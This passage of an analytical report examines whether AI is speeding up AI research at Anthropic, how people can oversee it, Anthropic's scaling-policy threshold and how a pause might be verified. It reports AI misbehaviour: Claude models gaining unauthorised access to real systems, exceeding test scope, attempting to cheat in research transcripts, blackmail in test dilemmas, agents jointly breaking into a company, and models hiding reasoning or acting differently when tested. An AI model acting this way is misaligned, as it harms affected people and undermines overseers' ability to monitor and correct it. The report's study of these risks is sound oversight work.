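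Training data could also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own successful attempts instead. AI research is also fairly well suited to this, because an agent can change a training program and measure the result. Biology is less suited to it, since many results require slow, expensive laboratory work.

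### Superintelligence within a year

On 6 November, the day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Cotra wrote that a "naive extrapolation" implied superintelligence within a year. She had estimated that researchers must be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI. If better models speed up researchers further, they will produce still better models sooner, and those models will speed them up again.

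A simple rule, much cruder than a serious forecast, shows how quickly progress could accelerate if the speed-up fed on itself. The rule is that the pace doubles with every two years' worth of progress, measured at the old rate. Starting at twice the old pace in November 2026, Anthropic would make about 3.4 years' worth of progress by November 2027, compared with two years' worth if the pace stayed at twice the old one. Under the rule, its pace by then would be six and a half times the old one. Five months later, the pace would be infinite, so the rule would have to fail before then.

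Cotra's conclusion depends on the acceleration compounding, and METR's main estimate does not show that it has. The estimate has a single bend, in October 2025, whereas a process that feeds on itself would keep bending the line upwards. dprkay's guess of a second rise during 2026 suggests compounding, and some of the redacted evidence may too, but the published scores are too few to show it clearly.

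Cotra's own reasoning also suggests that the compounding could stop, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner while human staff and compute keep growing at about their old rates. AI therefore has to speed up researchers more and more just to keep progress at twice its old pace. For progress to get faster still, AI's help has to grow more quickly than the problems get harder. Her extrapolation also depends on METR being right that AI is the main cause of the present acceleration.

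Her date also fits poorly with another extrapolation, by Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes. Todd extended Anthropic's figures on the share of research that Claude does and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might be doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. If he is right, people would still be doing part of the work when Cotra's year ends, so Amdahl's law would still apply. Superintelligence could arrive that soon only if partly automated research were already fast enough to produce it.

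### METR's search for bottlenecks

METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic that would keep the pace from rising further over the next year and found no obvious one, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns either. METR's information, which included Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, was better than any other outside group's, so its findings are the best available evidence against an early limit.

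It is hard to know how much weight to give it, because Anthropic redacted the details of both the bottlenecks and the forecasts. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. But researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life", which suggested such contributions could come soon.

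METR's finding is compatible with both Tadepalli's argument and O'Shei's. According to Barlark, METR expected no serious shortage of compute for experiments in the next 12 months, and Tadepalli thinks this is because Anthropic can keep adding chips. Adding chips would remove the bottleneck for a year, but it would not show that research can accelerate with a fixed number of chips, which is the case the growth model covers. A company with no shortage in 2027 could still have one in 2028.

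### What to watch for in 2027

Some results would favour one view over the other.

| Observation | If the speed-up feeds on itself | If it meets limits |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on Anthropic's index by November 2027 | Well over two years' worth at the old pace, with the line still bending upwards | Two years' worth or less, with a straight or flattening line |
| Periods when compute for experiments grows slowly | Progress keeps speeding up | Progress slows with it |
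| Methods that agents develop on small models | Most also work on the largest models | Most fail or need large experiments to fix |
| Time in which METR's time horizons double | Less than 3.6 months, and falling | Back towards seven months |

Faster progress on the index would not be enough to show that the speed-up is feeding on itself, because a company can also get it by using more chips. A flat line would not prove that the speed-up had met a limit either, since Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

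*METR Time Horizons*, written after METR revised its estimates in January 2026, predicts that the growth of time horizons, then about tenfold a year, will slow in 2026 or 2027. The prediction is based on the share of compute that companies spend on reinforcement learning, which had been rising rapidly but can't keep rising so fast once it is large. METR's November estimate, a doubling every 3.6 months, is still a tenfold increase a year, so the predicted slowdown had not appeared by then. If growth has not slowed by the end of 2027, either the explanation is wrong or something else, perhaps AI's help with research, is keeping growth fast.

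The comparison with compute needs figures that only the companies have. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, includes how the company allocates its compute and the share of AI research that AI performs. METR has not verified the compute allocation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies also track how many researchers they have and how much of their research budget they spend on computing instead of people. With several years of such figures, economists could estimate the returns to labour and to chips separately.

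Even good records would leave some doubt, because companies tend to add labour and chips at the same time. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to separate the two and measure how well one can replace the other. An AI company could run such a trial by giving some research teams ten times as many agents, others ten times the chips, and a third group both, then testing each team's best methods on a full-size model. If the teams with only more agents did nearly as well as those with both, a shortage of chips would be unlikely to stop the speed-up soon. If they did little better than teams given neither, the number of chips would largely determine the pace.

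## Whether people can oversee AI that builds AI

If AI development keeps speeding up, people will have to check more work in less time. In Anthropic's essay, Favaro and Clark expect the company's staff to stop writing code and only review it. Goldstein thinks they understate the danger, because the next generation of AI could fatally weaken people's ability to oversee it.

### From doing the work to checking it

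In their paper on measuring automation, Chan and colleagues say that people oversee AI development if they understand the process and use that understanding to control it, for instance by reviewing AI-written code for errors. They define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves.

Automation can widen this gap. Agents produce more code, experiments and decisions for people to review, and an agent's mistakes may be harder to notice than a colleague's. People who no longer do the work can also come to know a system less well and so miss signs that something is wrong with it. An Anthropic employee quoted in the essay described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

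In an invented example, a team used to merge 1,000 lines of code a day, and somebody read every line. One line in 1,000 had a serious fault, and readers caught 80% of the faults, so one got through every five days. The team now merges 8,000 lines a day and reads 4,000 of them, because its members no longer spend time writing code. The 4,000 unread lines contain four faults a day, and readers miss another 0.8 in the lines they read. In total, 4.8 faults now get through each day, 24 times as many as before, although the team merges only eight times as much code.

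The team could hold code back until someone has read it, but review would then limit how fast the team can work, and a company racing its competitors has a reason to review less code.

Chan and colleagues also describe ways automation could narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed records of their work, and a company can watch them continuously, which human staff would not accept. People who no longer write code have more time for oversight, though their employer may prefer them to start new projects. Chan and colleagues compare this with the move to higher-level programming languages, which let people write much more complex software that still did roughly what they intended. But programmers could stop checking machine code only because the tools that produce it very rarely make mistakes, and Claude is not yet that dependable.

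The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) writes in its 2026 post *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that progress has already outpaced several oversight practices. It adds that risks now emerge earlier, during development. That makes checks inside the company more important, because outsiders often can't test a model until its developer has been using it for some time.

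### Claude checking Claude

When people can't read everything, the obvious solution is to have AI check it. Claude already does some of this at Anthropic, where it reviews code and judges coding sessions. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that using one frontier agent to monitor another is typical.

Review works much less well if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the writer. Suppose Claude makes an error in 10% of its changes. If a reviewer misses one error in ten, whatever the cause, errors get through in 1% of changes. Now suppose half the errors come from a misconception the reviewer shares. It misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, so errors get through in 5.5% of changes. Adding a second copy of the same reviewer would only reduce this to about 5%.

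Something like this happened when Anthropic tried to improve Claude's behaviour in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which it could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe using a preference model, an automatic grader that Anthropic uses in training, to pick good examples for Claude to learn from. This worked worse than having an AI judge remove the examples that contained misbehaviour. They believe that the grader, like Claude, was poor at recognising good behaviour in these situations. They noticed the problem because they measured the results with a separate test.

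The number of records also makes it hard for people to check an AI reviewer's work. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, about 141,000 of them, and that this search missed a set containing a fourth incident. The company found the omission in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR.

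Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. A person spending one minute on each would need about 77 years of full-time work. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is good evidence that it can recognise incidents like those four, but much weaker evidence about kinds of misbehaviour nobody had thought to look for.

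### How a fault could pass from one model to the next

Favaro and Clark fear that the rare misalignment in today's models could grow more frequent and less understood as models build their successors. Claude already writes some of the material used to train later versions of Claude, which is one way a fault could pass from one model to the next.

In one of Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, Claude wrote requests for advice about difficult ethical situations, answered them, and then rewrote each answer to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. A model trained on the rewritten answers misbehaved in about 1% of test dilemmas, compared with 19% without the rewrite. Claude's judgement in rewriting the answers made the trained model better, but if Claude had a slightly wrong idea of good behaviour, it could pass that on too.

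Kutasov and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write the material because the more capable Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove. They could make that choice because they had a test for the misbehaviour. A fault that nobody has a test for is more dangerous, because people wouldn't know which model shouldn't write the training data.

A small risk in each generation can add up. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each time a model builds its successor, there is a 2% chance that the successor's alignment gets worse without anyone noticing. If the generations are independent, the chance that this happens at least once in twenty generations is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. At the rate Goldstein gives for new models, one every four months, twenty generations would take nearly seven years, but AI that builds its own successors might need much less time.

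The generations probably would not be independent, because a company is likely to use similar training methods and tests each time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that its tests have a serious blind spot, and that alignment worsens unnoticed in 20% of generations if they do and in none if they don't. The average risk per generation is still 2%, but the chance that alignment worsens at least once in twenty generations falls to about 10%. But if the blind spot exists, the company should expect alignment to worsen four times on average, with each decline adding to the last.

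The risk may also rise over time, since each model would help to train and test the next, and a misaligned model might do this badly. If the chance started at 2% and grew by a tenth with every generation, it would reach about 12% by the twentieth, and the chance of at least one worsening across all twenty would be about 70%. On the other hand, people might later find an old fault with better tools and remove it, which the 33% figure doesn't allow for.

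How rare misalignment is today depends heavily on what the model is doing. The search of 481 million transcripts found only four serious incidents of one type. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when UK AISI tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs (21%). These actions affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off the safeguards that Anthropic adds to generally released models, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. Milder problems also occur in Anthropic's own work. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) mentions Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

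A fault that almost never appears in everyday work can therefore be common in an unusual situation. An AI system in charge of building its own successor would be in a situation that nobody has records of.

### Models that align their successors

Favaro and Clark also describe a more hopeful possibility, in which well-aligned models that are good enough at research solve alignment problems that people have not solved, or are wise enough to halt development if they cannot solve them.

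There is some evidence for the first of these. In a follow-up to its April experiment with automated researchers, Anthropic had Claude look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including deception and flattery. Claude searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model, tested it and tried again. It found improvements for all ten without lowering the models' measured general abilities. The best methods also worked on tests that Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

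For deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap between a small model's score and a perfect one. Methods proposed by six experienced safety researchers closed 20%, but the researchers had no chance to test and revise their ideas.

Anthropic then tried something closer to a model aligning its successor. It gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This result is more encouraging than the April experiment's one trial on a full-size model.

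The result still depends on having good tests. Sonnet 5 could try so many solutions because it could check them against benchmarks, and some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. Anthropic also did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Another Claude model, acting as a monitor, found that Claude had tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts from this research.

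The idea that a model would halt development has much less support. The model would have to recognise that it could not make its successor safe, and then abandon its assigned task. Yet Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's security incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A model with these faults would tend to continue the work. People would also have to accept a model's decision to stop. If they no longer understood the research well, they might struggle to tell a wise refusal from a malfunction, and a company worried about its rivals could train the refusal away.

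### How far alignment training carries over

Nobody can test a model in every situation it will meet, so alignment training has to carry over to situations it did not include. Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of training carry over much better than others.

They first trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in dilemmas much like those in the test, but this lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient training material was the advice that Claude had rewritten, in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude only helps them think it through. It worked as well as a set of test-like dilemmas 28 times its size, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit.

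Training a model on dilemmas like those in the test could make oversight harder. It improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits, so overseers would lose a warning sign while most of the problem remained. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly in this way. That model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

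Kutasov and colleagues did most of this work on smaller and older models, and they say their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic. Seven months later, the company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less hopeful. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, because training can work well in some experiments and still fail often in practice. But the newer one suggests the methods from May did not solve the general problem.

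### Watching what models do

If training can't guarantee that a model behaves well, people need to be able to catch it when it doesn't. In May, Jordan Taylor of UK AISI gave his personal view that oversight was "pretty decent", because people could usually catch models that deliberately did something bad. He warned that this might be much harder with more capable models.

An investigation by METR found in August that hundreds of OpenAI's agents, all supposedly working in isolation, had joined in breaking into another company's systems. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models and found that, by December, many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected.

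One way to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes down while it works. Anthropic relied on this to look for cheating by its automated researchers, and was "cautiously optimistic" that it had caught most attempts because they still tended to appear in the model's reasoning. That may not last, as Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

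Goldstein fears that AI which keeps rewriting its own algorithms could become mathematically illegible to people. He gives no evidence for this, and it goes far beyond what anyone has observed, but Lindsey's finding is a small step in that direction. Anthropic's interpretability team is trying to compensate by examining activity inside the model. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

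### Signs that oversight is keeping pace

Chan and colleagues propose that companies take random samples of AI-generated work and record how people reviewed each item, what defects it had and when someone found them. A company's review would be keeping pace with its output if that output multiplied while the share of items with undetected defects stayed the same or fell. People would have to examine part of the sample thoroughly without Claude's help to find the defects that Claude and its automated reviewer both miss.

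Companies could also count attempts by AI systems to subvert real research, for example by sabotaging an experiment. This count is hard to interpret alone, because it can rise when detection improves and fall when detection gets worse. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest controlled tests in which a model is told to subvert the work and the company measures how often its oversight catches the model.

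Suppose a company catches 100 real attempts in a year and catches 80% of attempts in its tests. The true number of real attempts is about 125. The next year it catches 120, but its detection rate in tests has fallen to 40%, so the true number is about 300. The number caught has risen by 20%, while the total has more than doubled. These estimates are approximate because the tests use models told to misbehave, which may be easier or harder to catch than models that misbehave unprompted.

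A company could test whether misalignment grows from one generation to the next by giving every new model the same audit, which it never uses in training. It could also train two copies of a small model, one on material written by Claude and the other on material written by people, and compare their audit results. If the copies did equally well over several generations, that would be evidence against faults compounding through the training data. Real incidents would still matter, because models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them.

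Chan and colleagues also want companies to track how much time researchers spend on oversight and to list the actions that AI systems may take without a person's approval. The list would be fairly easy to compile. If it grew longer while the detection rate in controlled tests fell, the company would be giving AI systems control faster than it was learning to check how they used it.

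## Anthropic's own threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic has published a threshold for when AI is speeding up its research enough to warrant stronger safeguards. On 10 November 2026, it told prospective investors that it had met this threshold. Outsiders can't see most of the evidence for that conclusion, and meeting the threshold doesn't require the company to slow down.

### What counts as dramatic acceleration

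The threshold belongs to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, there are two ways to cross it. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost. Or AI progress could undergo "dramatic acceleration", for which Anthropic sets these conditions:

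- AI capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI.
- That pace is also twice the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automated research or engineering could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or chips.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

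Doubling the rate means making two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient at using it, which together are equivalent to nine times the compute. A year at double the rate would be equivalent to about 9 × 9 = 81 times the compute.

In July Anthropic decided that its threshold would not be crossed if AI only made up for a slowdown in other sources of progress. Suppose improvements become so hard to find that progress without AI would fall to half its old pace, and AI doubles that pace. AI would be making a large difference, but models would improve no faster than before. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", and in this example the pace might stay level. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

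### What Anthropic has to do after crossing it

The policy mostly calls for security, monitoring and disclosure. Anthropic plans to:

- fund ambitious research into protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers;
- keep logs of all critical AI development work, and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or by AI systems;
- assess Claude's alignment systematically, partly by examining the model's internal workings, and test whether its own audits are any good;
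- become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to find them;
- publish its progress and findings in Risk Reports, with review by at least one disinterested outside expert.

According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished its work on outdoing the bug bounty on 6 October, a month before it declared the threshold met. It had built an automated system to attack its own safeguards. Anthropic compared the system with the bug bounty only on the filters that block help with biological weapons, so the result provides little evidence about other kinds of misuse.

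Anthropic's recommendations for every frontier developer at this point are much more demanding. A developer should make a strong case that its models won't help even state-backed thieves or its own most privileged employees cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves. Anthropic adds that AI may by then do much of the research behind such a case, so people should consider whether the models have manipulated the evidence. It says it "cannot commit" to following these recommendations on its own.

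Anthropic does promise to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has built or will soon build a model that crosses the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It would then wait until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can already make that case. Anthropic would then delay until its own safeguards were at least as good.

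Neither promise covers a close race between companies whose safety is uncertain, which looks like the present situation. OpenAI is not far behind, so Anthropic is unlikely to have clear evidence that no rival will soon build a comparable model. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it would make that decision itself.

Until February 2026 the consequences would have been heavier, because the old policy barred training without adequate safeguards.

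### The reports of February and August

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published that same month, Anthropic estimated a "very low" risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research. Anthropic based this estimate mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

METR's May review concluded that the survey was weak evidence about the risk. METR criticised the small sample, the coarse answer choices and the way Anthropic framed the survey. Anthropic counted one missing answer as a no when it summarised the results.

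A bigger gap in the argument was that, as METR pointed out, Anthropic had not addressed the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. So Anthropic was probably right about the risk, although its report had not shown this.

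By August, Anthropic was reporting that its leading indicators, which are meant to show a change in pace early, pointed to a speed-up of less than twofold. Zinner (2026) adds in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic was fairly confident something other than AI had caused the faster progress of 2025, but believed AI had been a key factor in sustaining it.

The August report also disclosed an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company was not slowing development broadly, although it had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

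In November METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", because the private report implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. The criticism is fair, since nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within 2%. With an estimate of 1.97, Anthropic is as likely to have crossed the threshold as not.

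### From "may imminently meet" to met

Anthropic's next statements appeared in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed for its share sale on 26 October and then amended twice. Zinner compares the three versions. In the first, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. In that version, it also stated that it "may imminently meet" its threshold.

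On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

Both statements can be true, because the policy covers doublings that Anthropic expects as well as ones it has observed. Including forecasts makes sense, because by the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, researchers have already done the work that produced it, and a company that waited for the scores would strengthen its safeguards too late. But outsiders have even less chance of checking a forecast. Anthropic redacted its forecasts from METR's report, and Zinner notes that Anthropic does not say in the filing which models it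 means, how much acceleration it expects or when.

Cotra had reached the same conclusion four days earlier from METR's assessment. Her reading is reasonable, but applying the policy strictly to METR's numbers gives a different answer. On those numbers, Anthropic's models would be improving at about 1.2 times the old rate even without AI's help. The current pace is twice the old rate, so it is only about 1.7 times (2 ÷ 1.2) what Anthropic should expect without AI, and the policy requires it to be double.

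If AI's share of the increase stays at METR's figure of 80%, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate to meet that condition. That is within METR's range, so Anthropic may already have met it. But METR's central estimate is lower, so the case that the company has crossed the threshold depends largely on what Anthropic expects to happen next.

Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. When Anthropic updated that page on 2 December, the July version of the policy was still current. In the filing, the company said it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further. It publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, so the next is due by about the middle of February 2027.

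On 30 November, Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) explains that the company wanted time to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and could extend the delay in January. Delaying a release protects the public from a model that isn't ready, but it doesn't by itself stop Anthropic's researchers from using the model to build the next one, which is the activity the threshold concerns.

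Anthropic intends to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Marking its own work

Anthropic wrote the threshold, collects the data, decides whether it has crossed it, and can change the definition. It has changed the definition twice since February, in April and in July. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of February's rewrite, acknowledges that the company could always revise its commitments, though people easily got the impression that they were binding. A critical post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks how far Anthropic broke promises and how far it had benefited from people relying on them.

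The July change had a sensible purpose, but it also illustrates the problem. It excludes a case in which AI makes progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. A company that wanted to avoid declaring the threshold crossed would have welcomed this exclusion, and outsiders can't tell from the text which motive Anthropic had. Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later, which is evidence that it wasn't trying to avoid doing so.

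Anthropic faced few consequences for declaring that it had crossed the threshold, though. If crossing it still meant stopping work, the company would have had a strong reason to find that its speed-up was just below the line. With lighter consequences it has less reason to deny crossing, which makes the threshold more useful as a warning but less useful for stopping work. Securities law may also have encouraged Anthropic to disclose the risk, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can be liable to them. It doesn't have that legal incentive when it writes a voluntary report.

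In the arrangement's favor, the rule was public and Anthropic let outsiders check how it was applied. Cotra could compare METR's results with the policy and publish her answer before the company gave its own. METR's criticism may also have improved Anthropic's reporting. In May, METR asked for evidence that would serve as a leading indicator of progress, and by August Anthropic was citing leading indicators.

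METR worked on widely varying terms. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and looked for signs that AI was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic. It did not try to verify whether the company had crossed any threshold in its policies. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) followed the next month with a lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

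| METR's work in 2026 | What METR had to go on | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September evaluation of Opus 5.5 | Evidence including ten business days of testing the model | Could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved |
| October review by Jurkovic and colleagues | Only the internal version of the August report | Could veto publication or redact any part, but did neither |
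| November review of the section on automated research | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

The November terms were the best for readers because METR could at least tell them where something was missing. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but would accept them if the alternative was no report.

The policy sets a higher standard for models that cross the threshold. If the public version of a Risk Report omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions, an outside reviewer must receive a version with only legally necessary redactions. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and must be approved by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days and can restrict them only to protect confidential information.

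It is unclear whether this rule now applies. Anthropic must arrange such a review when a report covers a model that it has concluded crosses the threshold. But it declared the threshold met because of future models, and has not said that any existing model crosses it. The company could therefore argue that nothing has triggered the rule yet, although its plans for this stage also include outside review.

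Anthropic could make the threshold much harder to manipulate by specifying the calculation in advance. It would name the index, the three earlier generations that set the baseline, and the method for estimating progress without AI. A reviewer with full access would then announce the result. METR could check the present declaration more simply. It has already seen Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, so once that model exists, METR could say whether the forecasts were accurate without publishing the figures.

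### Internal use and the law

Anthropic's policy covers models it never releases. Risk Reports must include any internal model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. But the policy is voluntary, and the company deals with its legal duties in separate documents.

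California's SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier AI developers to publish a framework that covers how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of these risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

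SB 53 has no equivalent of Anthropic's threshold. It defines catastrophic risk by the harm that a single incident could do, such as killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, so a company could double the pace of its research without crossing a legal threshold. On 30 November, Amodei published an outline for legislation that would create such a threshold by setting speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. SB 53 does require companies to give state officials regular information about internal use, but the public can't see it because the summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

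## Whether a pause could be agreed and verified

Anthropic's policy rarely obliges it to stop while its rivals continue, so a long halt would need an agreement. Favaro and Clark write in the Anthropic essay that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, so that alignment research and society can keep up. They say the Anthropic Institute will do research and "take actions" to help build the systems a credible pause would require. They expect Anthropic would slow down or pause if such systems existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

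This is a prediction about the company's behaviour, not a promise, and it comes with demanding conditions:

- Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, have to agree to stop.
- They have to stop under the same conditions.
- Each has to be able to verify that the others have stopped, and that nobody is using the pause to jump ahead in secret.
- The agreement has to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates.

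Favaro and Clark don't say what should trigger a pause, what should end it or who should decide, and all three questions are difficult. A trigger based on the speed of research would depend on figures that only the companies have. A pause with a fixed end date might finish before anyone had made AI safer. If it lasted until alignment was good enough, the developers would need someone they all trusted to judge that, and a government with its own AI industry would have a stake in the decision.

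### Why developers might cheat

In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Two developers would both be better off if both slowed down than if both continued, but each does better by continuing, whatever the other does. The table shows this with invented payoffs, where higher numbers are better and developer A's payoff comes first in each pair.

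| Without verification | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. B faces the same choice, so both continue and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused.

Now suppose that inspectors have an 80% chance of catching a developer that continues in secret, early enough for the other to resume work. If they do, both developers end up with 1. On average, the developer that cheats gets (0.2 × 4) + (0.8 × 1) = 1.6, and the one that paused gets 0.8.

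| With an 80% chance of detection | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0.8, 1.6 |
| **A continues** | 1.6, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

A should now pause if it expects B to pause, but it still does slightly better by continuing if it expects B to cheat. Detection can therefore sustain a pause that both sides expect to hold, but it doesn't create that expectation. Anthropic's position that it would pause if the others verifiably did makes sense given the payoffs in the second table, but would be a mistake given those in the first.

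The more a party could gain by cheating, the more reliable detection has to be. If getting ahead alone is worth W and the chance of detection is d, cheating is worse than pausing only if d is greater than (W − 3) / (W − 1). That means d must be above one third if W is 4, and above about 78% if W is 10. Favaro and Clark expect the gain to be very large, because whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead.

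The prize also depends on how dangerous developers think the technology is. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, has compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Someone who agrees would put little value on getting there first, and if W is below 3, there is no temptation to cheat. Evidence of danger could therefore help an agreement as much as better inspections, but only if it convinces both sides.

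### What inspectors could detect

Favaro and Clark consider AI a much harder arms control problem than earlier technologies, even if the aim is only to detect cheating and not to prove that nobody has cheated. They write that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and use general-purpose inputs. The chips that train a model can also be used to answer customers' questions, and the finished model is a file that someone can copy.

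Large data centres are hard to hide. A training run on 100,000 H100 chips, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling, needs 140 megawatts, roughly what 115,000 American homes use. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and the electricity supplier knows how much power the site uses. Power records also give some clues about the work, because training keeps chips busy day and night while demand from customers rises and falls. But an operator could disguise training by filling the quiet hours with other work, so energy monitoring is better at finding a data centre than at showing what it does.

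The United Nations (2025) science brief on verifying frontier AI identifies computing power as one of the most promising things to check. Examining the models themselves is less promising, because the tools for understanding their inner workings cannot reliably prove anything to another party.

To check computing power, regulators would first need to know where the chips are. Only a few factories make the most advanced ones, so regulators could register each chip at the factory, record its sale and send inspectors to confirm that it is where the owner says. The register would miss smuggled chips, chips sold before it began, and any that a government made in secret.

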